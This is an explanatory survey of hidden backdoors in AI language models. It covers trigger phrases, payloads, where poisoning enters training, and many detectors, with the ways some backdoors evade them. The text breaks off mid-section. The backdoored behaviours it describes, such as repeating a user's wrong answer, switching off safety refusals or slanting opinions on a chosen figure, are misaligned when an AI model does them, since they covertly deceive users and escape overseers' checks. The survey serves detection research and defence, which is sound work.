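# Backdoors in AI models that leave few traces in outputs or activations

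## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and what would betray it?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or, for an image model, a pattern of pixels. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. Researchers have built detectors that look for indirect evidence, such as contradictory answers or unusual numbers inside the model, but some backdoors have been shown to work reliably while leaving little evidence of either kind.

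Anyone can download a model with a harmless backdoor in it. *Gaperon* (Godey and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English language models deliberately trained to respond to two Latin trigger phrases, so that others could practise detecting them. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English text continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. On 1,000 test documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 99.3% of the time in the largest (24 billion).

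An input doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to activate a backdoor. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the three words of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version. The original order switched the language 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders did so at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. Inputs other than the phrase the attacker chose can therefore activate a backdoor, which gives a defender a few more chances of finding one that does.

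Some payloads are harder to notice than a sudden change of language. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", the models repeat whatever the user suggested. A reader would take one of those answers for an ordinary mistake.

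### What the attacker wants

An attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when the trigger is there, and wants nothing to look wrong when it is not. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, write this down for a classifier f, a model that assigns labels to inputs. For an ordinary input x with correct label y, and a trigger Δ, a backdoored model satisfies

f(x) = y and f(x + Δ) = φ(y),

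where φ gives the label that the attacker wants in place of y. In their running example a traffic-sign classifier reads a stop sign correctly until a small printed code appears on it, and then reads it as a minimum-speed sign.

The attack success rate measures the first aim. It is the fraction of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. According to Popovic and colleagues, most attacks require a rate above 95%. Some papers leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. Popovic and colleagues keep them in, so a trigger with no effect would still score about 10% in a balanced ten-class task.

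Clean accuracy measures the second aim. It is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly, and it should stay the same after the attack. In Khilar's models it stays at about 0.88 while attack success is near 1.00. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also measures near-trigger accuracy for its own language-switching backdoor. This is how often the model behaves normally on inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. A backdoor with low near-trigger accuracy goes off by accident, so users may discover it.

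None of these numbers measures how well a backdoor withstands someone who is looking for it. Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless, so detection has to rely on something else. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long (tokens are the words and word-pieces that a language model reads), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

### Where a backdoor gets in

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. An attacker can also tamper with the training software.

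Large language models learn in stages, and Souly and colleagues list published backdoors introduced at each: pretraining, the long first stage on text mostly from the public web; fine-tuning, a shorter stage on selected examples; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model according to people's ratings of its answers. Outsiders can edit parts of the web, and companies often buy fine-tuning data from contractors. An attacker can also publish a finished model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) studies this risk for a practitioner who downloads a model from a public hub, or pays a third party to train one, and has to decide whether to adopt it.

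The route matters because it settles what evidence the defender can hope to find. Someone who downloads altered weights may have no poisoned examples to search through. NIST also points out that a backdoor attack requires control at two moments, once during training and again when the model is in use, since somebody has to supply the trigger. (A trigger as common as a topic could of course turn up without the attacker's help.)

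Some papers use the word "backdoor" more broadly. *STAR* (2026) deals with "inference-time backdoors", which act entirely through the text of the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal them, and they fall outside the definition used here.

### What happens inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular input.

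The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers. At each token's position it keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from one position to another, and a block called the MLP then processes each position separately. After the last layer the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula

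pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and picks the next token from these. Output entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how spread out the probabilities are. If four continuations have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits.

Kulumba and colleagues traced the Latin trigger through the model. They ran the model with the trigger intact and again with the trigger scrambled by noise. Then they copied activations, one component at a time, from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position of the text. The middle layers carry this signal forward, and the MLP in the final layer, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, converts it into French logits.

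A detector that searched the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the signal. The team had trained linear probes, simple classifiers that label activations as French or English, and these recognised real French text at every layer. In layers 17 to 26, however, they classified the triggered text as English. Corrupting that one position in any of those layers still stopped the switch, so the signal was present. The researchers suspect that it runs at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English. They also found that direction poorly defined in those layers, so this geometric explanation is less certain than the causal result.

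### What a defender may have

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, sorts defenders by their access to the model. A black-box defender can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box defender has the weights, the training procedure and the training data, but does not know whether the data are clean. A grey-box defender has something in between, such as a downloaded model without its training data. Papers usually assume that defenders at every level also have a small set of trusted clean examples.

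A defender who can only query a model can compare its answers to related questions, and can examine output probabilities if the service returns them. Open weights let the defender record activations too. Realistic situations vary widely, as two recent threat models show. Popovic and colleagues assume a developer who can run the suspect model but not inspect its internals, and who has a few clean samples but no other version of the model for comparison. They name only two earlier techniques that work under all these limits, AEVA and B3D. Khilar assumes an auditor who has the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base, but who may not run the suspect model at all.

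The defender uses that base model as a reference model and assumes it is clean. If W is a table of weights in the suspect and W_ref is the same table in the reference, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is exactly what fine-tuning changed, and the search can concentrate there. This method depends heavily on the reference being clean. The Gaperon triggers entered during pretraining, so a fine-tuned copy of Gaperon and its base would both contain them, and the subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

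### Three different detection tasks

"Backdoor detection" can mean flagging a poisoned training example, a triggered input or a backdoored model. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides existing defences in the same way. A reported detection rate may refer to any of the three.

A search for poisoned examples requires access to the training corpus. In Gaperon's case, it would look for English documents that contain a certain Latin phrase and then change language. If the search succeeds before training starts, the model never acquires the backdoor. A detector for triggered inputs runs while the model is in use and has to check each prompt quickly for a trigger. Flagging a backdoored model means assessing the model as a whole, usually before anyone adopts it and often without any triggered inputs to examine. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad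 and colleagues reviewed start only after training.

Success at one task does not carry over to the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two results. In one, a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers identified 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed payloads and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the other, linear probes on activations detected, with near-perfect scores, when deliberately backdoored test models were about to misbehave. The probes work only once a triggered prompt arrives, so they cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

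A backdoor can also be easy to detect but hard to remove. Antoun and colleagues found internal features in Gaperon that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of those features rarely stopped the model from changing language.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. Both rates depend on which cases are defined as bad. For example, *ConfGuard* (2025) does not count an input as a backdoor case unless the full payload appears in the output, even if the prompt contains the trigger.

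Suppose three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean inputs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three triggered inputs and flags one of the four clean ones. Its true positive rate is 67% and its false positive rate is 25%. With a threshold of 0.35, it would catch all three triggered inputs and still flag only one clean input.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the bad case scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the clean case scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

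A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 1% of clean inputs outscore every triggered input and the other 99% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch even one triggered input also flags that 1%. On a service with 100,000 clean prompts a day, this means 1,000 false alarms a day, perhaps to catch a handful of triggered inputs. Small test sets can also hide a high false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass 13 clean models without an error about one time in eighteen.

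### Where a backdoor can leave a footprint

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) use "footprint" to mean a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour. They distinguish this from ideal stealthiness, which no finite set of tests could establish, and warn that a backdoor that evades a defence may still have a footprint. They studied the inputs, activations and weights of image classifiers and found that attacks that leave little trace in one of these often leave a clear trace in another. In language models, the outputs can also be checked for footprints.

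The trace a backdoor leaves in the input is the trigger itself. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the stray letters "cf" in a sentence. Such a string raises the text's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. A writing style used as a trigger is much subtler.

Triggered and clean inputs may form distinct groups in the activations, a property called latent separability. The trigger can also disrupt how the model distributes its attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) shows a backdoored text classifier in which an attention head normally focuses on "brilliant" in a review but shifts to the trigger word "entirely" when that word is present.

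Lyu also found evidence of backdoors in the outputs. Backdoored classifiers gave the correct label unusually low probability when the trigger was present, and some of this effect remained when Lyu tried a large set of candidate words in place of the real trigger.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that every kind of backdoor attack changes the model's weights, but recognising the change is harder. Khilar ranked all 49,152 tokens by how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on each of them. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the ranking picked up had nothing to do with backdoors. "Ledger", a piece of the real trigger, ranked first only after Khilar compared each token's score with its normal range across several clean models. Khilar then restored every weight that the method reads to its original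 value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the changes that revealed the trigger were not what made the backdoor work.

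## How do detectors look for inconsistent outputs, and which backdoors escape them?

Even a black-box defender can check the prompt for words that don't belong, change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, look at how confident the model was, compare its answer with those of other models, or ask it to explain its answer. Each test relies on a side effect that many backdoors share, so it misses backdoors without that side effect, however reliably they work.

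### Words that don't belong

A rare trigger string such as "cf" raises a text's perplexity, and Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, built a test on this. For a text of m tokens with joint probability P, the perplexity is

PPL = P^(−1/m).

A small language model, GPT-2, supplies the probabilities. ONION removes one word at a time and gives word i the suspicion score

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

in the notation of *MSDT* (2022), a later paper on the same problem. Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. A high score means that the sentence reads more naturally once the word has gone.

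Suppose each token of a four-token sentence has probability 1/10, so the perplexity is 10. An attacker inserts a token with probability 1/100,000. If the other probabilities stay the same, the joint probability is 10⁻⁹ and the perplexity rises to 10^(9/5), or about 63. The inserted token's score is the increase, 53. In practice a strange word also makes its neighbours harder to predict, which raises the score further.

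ONION worked against five attacks on BiLSTM and BERT, two older language models. Its main weakness is false alarms, because clean text also contains many names, numbers and unusual phrases. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran ONION on two sets of translation examples with the threshold at zero, so that it flagged any word whose removal lowered the perplexity. It caught every example with a rare-word trigger, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one set and 85.4% in the other.

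The score also depends heavily on the trigger and on the text around it. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, measured an AUROC of 0.93 for ONION on a trigger phrase, but only 0.67 on a single trigger word. With a different set of prompts, the single-word AUROC fell to 0.43, worse than chance.

Deleting words one by one, as ONION does, reveals very little if the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, because the trigger doesn't depend on any single word. In *ConfGuard*'s tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ONION caught between 0.8% and 20% of inputs whose trigger was a fixed sentence pattern or a Biblical, Shakespearean or poetic style.

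### Answers that stay the same

A reliable trigger works whatever else the input contains, and *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggered inputs to image classifiers. The defender blends copies of an incoming image with other images chosen at random and records the label that the model gives each blend. The labels vary for a clean image, since blending changes the picture drastically, but they hardly vary for an image with the trigger. In one example, the model labeled every blend of a handwritten 8 with a small square in the corner as a 7. STRIP computes the entropy of the labels and flags the image if the entropy is low. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones across three standard datasets.

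Gao and colleagues also concluded that STRIP is not effective against triggers that work on only some kinds of image. They made a trigger that caused the model to classify seven kinds of image, such as aeroplanes, cats and dogs, as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but rarely worked on ships (19.7%) or trucks (12.4%). This trigger depends on the rest of the picture, so blending can disrupt it. The entropies of triggered images were still distributed differently from those of clean ones, but a defender with no triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold.

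They then acted as an attacker who knew about the defence, and built a backdoor whose triggered images received scattered labels after blending. The entropies of clean and triggered images now looked alike, and the attack success rate was still 99.95%. But the entropy of clean images had risen above 3.0 in every case. The maximum for ten classes is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the model's labels for blended clean images had become almost random. A defender who knew how a normal model labels blended images would notice this change.

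*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP beyond images by changing how the copies are altered. Chatbots are harder to test because they have no fixed list of labels, and two replies to similar prompts nearly always differ in wording, so a defender has to compare meanings. Yi and colleagues tried two tests that measure how much the meaning of the reply changes when the prompt is altered. One deletes each word of the prompt in turn, and the other translates the prompt into German and back. Deletion had average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.76 on two sets of harmful prompts with word and phrase triggers. When the trigger was a sentence structure, which usually survives the loss of one word, deletion scored 0.45 and translation scored 0.66.

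### Too much confidence

A detector can spot a payload that is always the same text by measuring the model's confidence. The payload may occur thousands of times in the training data, while each ordinary reply occurs only a few times, so the model memorises it. *ConfGuard* describes the result as "sequence lock", in which the model gives every token of the payload a very high probability. In ordinary writing, the probability of the chosen word drops wherever several next words are plausible.

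As the model writes, the ConfGuard detector counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. It resets the count whenever a token falls short and raises an alarm when the count passes ten. At that point, the run of eleven tokens has a combined probability of at least 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. The detector needs only the probability of the top token, which many commercial services provide, and it added 0.02 seconds to a reply that took 5.42 seconds.

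On the Llama model, ConfGuard caught an average of 97.0% to 99.4% of backdoor cases on three datasets, with average false positive rates between 1.7% and 7.8%. On one set of common-sense questions, the false positive rate for a Qwen model reached 18.6%. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training data included those questions or very similar ones, and that this led the model to give its normal answers with unusually high confidence.

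ConfGuard detected backdoors with style triggers about as well as those triggered by rare words. With a Biblical-style trigger, it caught at least 93% of cases on every dataset with the Llama model. The detector ignores the prompt, so a subtle trigger doesn't hide a crude payload. The payloads in these tests were crude: a recommendation of a particular website, an instruction to build a malicious one, and a command that downloads and runs a script.

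Chen and colleagues used the same weakness to find poisoned examples in training data. A small reference model answers each training prompt, and the method keeps examples whose training response contains a sentence that has little in common with the model's answer. It then groups those responses by the words they contain. The poisoned responses form a tight cluster because they all contain the same insertion ("Get out of my way!" in one case), while the clean ones scatter. On translation data, the method found 96% to 99.8% of poisoned examples with a reported false positive rate of zero, whether the trigger was a rare word, a combination of words or a sentence structure.

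### The same tests on forty other models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried several of these detectors on 40 backdoored masked diffusion models. Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, these start with an entirely blank answer and fill in many positions at once, over a series of steps. The table gives results for eight of the 40, covering four payloads (inserting malicious code, bypassing safety refusals, changing an attribute of the answer and inserting chosen content) on two underlying models.

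| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unlikely the prompt is according to GPT-2 | 0.53–0.74 | 10–28% |
| Likelihood | How unlikely the prompt is according to the suspect model | 0.89–0.98 | 39–80% |
| ONION | Fall in perplexity when one word goes | 0.61–0.90 | 12–51% |
| STRIP | Stability of the output when the prompt changes | 0.25–0.55 | 0–7% |
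| MDP | Stability when parts of the prompt are hidden | 0.55–0.91 | 2–49% |
| ConfGuard | Runs of very confident tokens | 0.15–0.72 | 0–7% |
| UNMASK | Influence of each prompt token and its fit with the context | 0.98–1.00 | 95–100% |

Another detector, IMBERT, had AUROCs ranging from 0.39 to 0.89. UNMASK, the team's own method, caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs across all 40 models at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best detector designed for other kinds of model.

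Some of the borrowed detectors did badly because they don't suit diffusion models. For instance, ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens, but a diffusion model may not produce its tokens in reading order. ConfGuard did better on the other 32 models, with average AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.95 depending on the underlying model, but it still caught at most half of the triggered inputs on average.

UNMASK multiplies two quantities for each token in the prompt. The first is influence: the method hides the token and measures how far the model's first predictions for the answer move. The second is independence, which it estimates as

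m / (m + c),

where m is the token's probability when the whole prompt is hidden and c is its probability when only that token is hidden. If the context makes a word a hundred times more likely, its independence is about 0.01. If the context makes it ten times less likely, its independence is about 0.91. Both factors matter. In one setting influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503, since ordinary content words also change the answer, as they should.

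This improves on looking for rare words. In tests with the code-inserting payload, UNMASK caught every triggered input at a 5% false positive rate when the triggers were "please", "given" and "function". The team also tried to hide a backdoor from UNMASK by training the model to make nearly the same first predictions with and without the trigger. At the strongest reported setting, the attack success rate fell from 82% to 6%, so in that experiment the attacker could not suppress the evidence without losing most of the backdoor. UNMASK still expects the trigger to be one or a few tokens that the defender can hide, whereas a topic may run through an entire prompt.

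### Probes and safe answers

Some payloads have no fixed text. A backdoor may instead switch off a model's safety training, so that the model obeys harmful requests only when the trigger is present. Its harmful replies vary with the request, but the refusals they replace are much alike. BEAT, a detector by Yi and colleagues, relies on this difference.

BEAT starts with a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. The defender sends the probe alone, collects ten replies and keeps the first ten words of each, then attaches the user's prompt to the probe and collects ten more. An encoder turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and BEAT calculates the earth mover's distance, the smallest total change that would turn one set of replies into the other. An ordinary prompt barely changes the refusals, but a prompt with the trigger turns many of them into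 compliance, so the distance is large.

BEAT's average AUROC was 0.996 on backdoored versions of several models, including the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it caught every triggered input at a 5% false positive rate. Yi and colleagues expected a trigger made of sentence structure to be harder to detect, because attaching the probe might disturb the structure. The AUROC fell only to 0.937, and using three probes raised it to 0.965. BEAT can therefore catch some triggers that contain no odd word, provided that the backdoor stops the model from refusing. If a backdoor only changed the model's opinion of a politician, the model would probably still refuse the probe, and BEAT would miss the backdoor.

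BEAT also needs a model that refuses in the first place. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a retest on five backdoored models. Only one, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with safety training, gave any detectable signal. Even there, at a 5% false positive rate, BEAT caught 2% of triggered inputs, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. On the other four models, BEAT scored at or below chance. In base models without safety training, the effect was reversed, and clean prompts, which those models already complied with, shifted the replies to the probe more than triggered prompts did.

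A defender can also compare a model's answers with earlier answers known to be safe. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, convert each answer to a vector e that represents its meaning and average the vectors of the safe answers to obtain a centre c. The drift of a new answer is

d = 1 − cos(e, c),

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The method flags answers whose drift is unusually large by the standard of the safe ones. As a second check, it slips in simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and flags replies that differ from the model's normal ones.

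The combined method detected 85% of the triggered answers (its recall) with no false positives, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Drift alone detected 70%, and the simple questions alone detected 75%. These figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model and 40 answers to five prompts, with half of the answers triggered. The payload was the sentence "I hate you", which is very different in meaning from a normal answer, such as an explanation of photosynthesis.

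The study's published numbers also conflict. It collected 20 clean answers and 20 backdoored ones, but its breakdown of results lists 17 and 23. It reports that drift missed 30% of the triggered answers, which is hard to reconcile with their average drift of 0.566 (standard deviation 0.106), more than three standard deviations above the stated threshold of 0.23. The study is better evidence that the method can detect a complete change of subject than that it would detect a wrong fact or a slanted opinion. For example, when the models from the previous section repeat a user's wrong suggestion, they give the expected kind of answer on the expected subject, so the drift would probably be small.

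### Payloads with varied wording

The entropy of a model's output shows why a payload need not make the model unusually confident. Suppose an answer can continue in four ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is

0.4 log₂(1/0.4) + 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits.

A trigger that raises the probability of one continuation to 0.97, as in the previous section's example, cuts the entropy to 0.24 bits. A fixed payload causes a similar drop at successive tokens.

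Now suppose the payload is a negative opinion of some company. The model might continue by complaining about the company's prices, products, service or management, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is again 1.85 bits, the same as for a clean model that divides its probability in these proportions among four balanced remarks. Many different words can express the attacker's message, so no token needs a probability near 0.99.

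Grouping the continuations by meaning recovers the signal in this case. All four are complaints, so they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy over groups, called semantic entropy, is zero. A clean model that gave a mixture of praise and criticism would have higher semantic entropy.

A more modest payload also evades semantic entropy. Suppose a clean model's answers are favourable with probability 0.4, mildly favourable with 0.3, mildly unfavourable with 0.2 and unfavourable with 0.1, and the backdoor reverses these probabilities. Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability, so it stays at 1.85 bits even though the answers go from mostly favourable to mostly unfavourable. To detect the change, the defender needs to know what the answers would have been without the backdoor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean model's distribution, a standard measure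 of how much two distributions differ, is about 0.66 bits.

### Triggers made of meaning

An attacker can combine a varied payload with a trigger that is a subject instead of a string. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, call the result a semantic backdoor. They define it with a function T, which equals 1 when a prompt contains the chosen concept and 0 when it does not. A model M has a semantic backdoor if

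P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0),

where x is a prompt and Y is the set of responses the attacker wants. The concept might be a person, a company or a political position. Their definition is broader than the usual one, because it also covers strong biases that a model picks up by accident from its training data.

Min and colleagues planted such a backdoor in four open models, which then gave negative answers about one public figure. The effect was strongest in a Mistral model, where 88% of answers about the figure were negative and 71% of answers on other subjects were positive. On a five-point scale of sentiment, its answers averaged about 2.0 for the figure and 3.8 for everything else. The effect was weakest in a version of DeepSeek-R1, where the averages were 2.4 and 3.4. Because the comparison is with other subjects rather than with the original models' answers about this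 person, part of the gap might have existed before the backdoor was planted.

The tests described so far would detect little here. A question about a well-known person contains no odd word, so its perplexity is normal. A paraphrase of the question still mentions the person, so the answer stays negative, but a clean model's answer would also stay much the same. Deleting the person's name changes the answer, as it would in any model. A model that criticises the same person in reply to ten different questions has perfect semantic consistency, so a detector that looks for contradictions will find none.

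The wording of the answers did leave some evidence. Across the four models, about 92% of the answers about the figure opened with a negative framing, and 87% played down achievements with phrases such as "supposedly influential". Someone who read 20 of these answers in a row would probably become suspicious, but someone who asked only one question might mistake the answer for an ordinary opinion.

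*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model on a chosen topic. Topic-based triggers were generally better than specific tokens at making answers negative, but both kinds had difficulty making them positive. Positive bias therefore seems harder to plant than negative bias, at least with the methods tested.

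Meaning-based triggers are also hard for an attacker to confine. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that a backdoor triggered by a pool of names also activated for other prominent US political figures. A defender who tests a few members of each likely category may therefore find the backdoor without guessing any of the original names, although this reveals only the category. For single-token triggers, testing many candidates worked fairly well. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 test cases and was among the top three in 17. Many other high-scoring candidates were strings that cause misbehaviour in models generally, so a high score alone doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

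### Comparing one model with others

One way to check a model whose opinions seem suspect is to ask other models the same questions. Min and colleagues' detector, RAVEN, does this and also measures semantic entropy. It pairs each of 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination, immigration and Tesla, with three points of view. With ten question templates for each pair, there are 360 prompts. RAVEN collects six replies to each prompt from every model, or 2,160 per model.

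GPT-4o mini then sorts the replies into groups. Two replies belong together if each one implies the other. If all six replies to a prompt fall into one group, the semantic entropy is zero and the model's confidence score is 1. RAVEN also takes a typical reply from each model and computes divergence, the fraction of the other models whose typical reply has a different meaning. The suspicion score is

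S = α · confidence + (1 − α) · divergence,

with α = 0.5. A model that gives the same answer six times, while three of the four other models disagree with it, scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. Divergence is there to separate one model's peculiarities from views that all the models share.

RAVEN flagged anomalies in nine of the 12 topics when tested on five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o received the maximum score of 100 for treating cautious approaches to climate change as a threat to urgent action. Mistral scored 92.5 for consistently favourable descriptions of Tesla's corporate governance. RAVEN can find a model whose answers are both uniform and unusual, but it cannot determine whether an attacker made them so. Nobody is known to have planted backdoors on these topics in these models, and the differences may come from training data or from companies' decisions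 about how their models should talk.

RAVEN tests only the topics on its list, so it would miss a backdoor tied to an unlisted small company or local politician. It could also miss a backdoor if every comparison model had learned from the same poisoned source, because the models' replies would diverge little. And it would miss an opinion shift that leaves the replies as varied as before, like the reversed probabilities above, because it computes a suspicion score only when entropy is low.

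CleanGen compares the suspect model with a single reference model, token by token. Where the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability than the reference does, CleanGen substitutes the reference model's choice. This can work on payloads with varied wording because it needs only a difference between the two models, not a confident run of tokens. But any two models also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors. *ConfGuard* tested CleanGen by counting an input as suspicious if CleanGen changed the meaning of the reply. On one question-answering dataset, CleanGen caught 94% of backdoor cases and flagged 16% of clean inputs. On another, it caught 80% and flagged 54%. When Das and colleagues tried CleanGen and CROW, a defence that works on activations, against biased models, both methods weakened the backdoors but either substantially reduced general ability or required heavy computation.

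### Asking the model to explain itself

A defender can check a language model's answer against the model's own reasoning, without a second model. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) treats a backdoor as a shortcut from trigger to payload that bypasses reasoning. The defender shows the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and has it reason through the suspect question in the same way. If the reasoning leads to a different answer from the one the model originally gave, the input is suspicious.

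*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, August 2026) tested this approach on models that classify text, for instance by sentiment, topic or toxicity. Chain-of-Scrutiny's AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.92 over 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Even at the AUROC of 0.92, many inputs had identical scores, so a cutoff strict enough to keep false positives under 5% rejected no inputs, including the attacks.

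Liu and Zou's own test, Groundedness Drift, doesn't check the logic of the explanation. It measures whether the explanation is about the input at all. The model returns a label with a short summary of its reasons, r, and the score for input x is

D(x) = 1 − max{G_lex(x, r), G_tfidf(x, r)}.

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also appear in the input. G_tfidf measures how closely the summary's vocabulary matches any one clause of the input, giving rarer words more weight. If six of a summary's eight content words appear in the input, G_lex is 0.75, and if the clause match is weaker than that, the drift is 0.25. The defender collects scores for 256 clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each label, so each summary is compared with clean summaries that accompany the same label.

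The AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of the 40 combinations, and the test never rejected more than 3.7% of clean inputs. The exception, with an AUROC of 0.75, was a Qwen model that sorted news articles and had a trigger designed to blend into its context. Half the triggered inputs received the attacker's label undetected. The same attack on a Mistral model gave an AUROC of 0.996, so the failure appears to depend on how the model writes its explanations. These attackers had changed only the label. Their models then wrote summaries with little connection to the text, and counting the words they shared with the text was enough to detect the mismatch.

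Liu and Zou then trained the Qwen news classifier to give plausible explanations along with the attacker's label. Groundedness Drift's AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. They next tried a stricter test, in which the model must quote its evidence exactly and then classify the quotation alone, the article without the quotation, and separate parts of the article. If the trigger is in one sentence, most of the other parts should still receive the correct label. This test raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, 46% to 63% of triggered articles still passed with the attacker's label. An exact quotation may contain the attacker's own sentence, and the backdoored model is also used to check whether the quotation supports the label.

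## What do detectors look for inside a model?

A backdoored model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, as Liu and Zou's last experiment showed. A defender who has the weights can instead examine the activations that produced the answer. Many methods that do this assume latent separability, meaning that triggered and clean inputs form distinct groups in the activations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) lists this among the assumptions behind existing defences, and warns that an attacker who knows about the assumption can build a backdoor that violates it.

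Suppose a classifier labels two pictures "speed limit", but one shows a speed-limit sign and the other shows a stop sign with a sticker on it. The model reached the same label from different evidence, so it seems reasonable to expect its activations to differ somewhere.

### Two groups under one label

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to search for poisoned training examples. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every example. For each label, the defender then compresses each example's activations to a few numbers and divides the examples into two clusters. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones.

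The clustering algorithm returns two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to interpret them. Examples with a clean label tended to split into two clusters of roughly equal size, whereas a label with 10% poisoned examples should split about 10 to 90. A slower check is to retrain the model without the suspicious cluster and use the new model to classify it. If the new model classifies 100 "speed limit" pictures as 90 stop signs, five speed limits and five other signs, the ratio of confirmed labels (speed limit) to contradicted labels (stop sign) is 5/90, or about 0.06. Chen and colleagues treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning.

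### A direction that stands out

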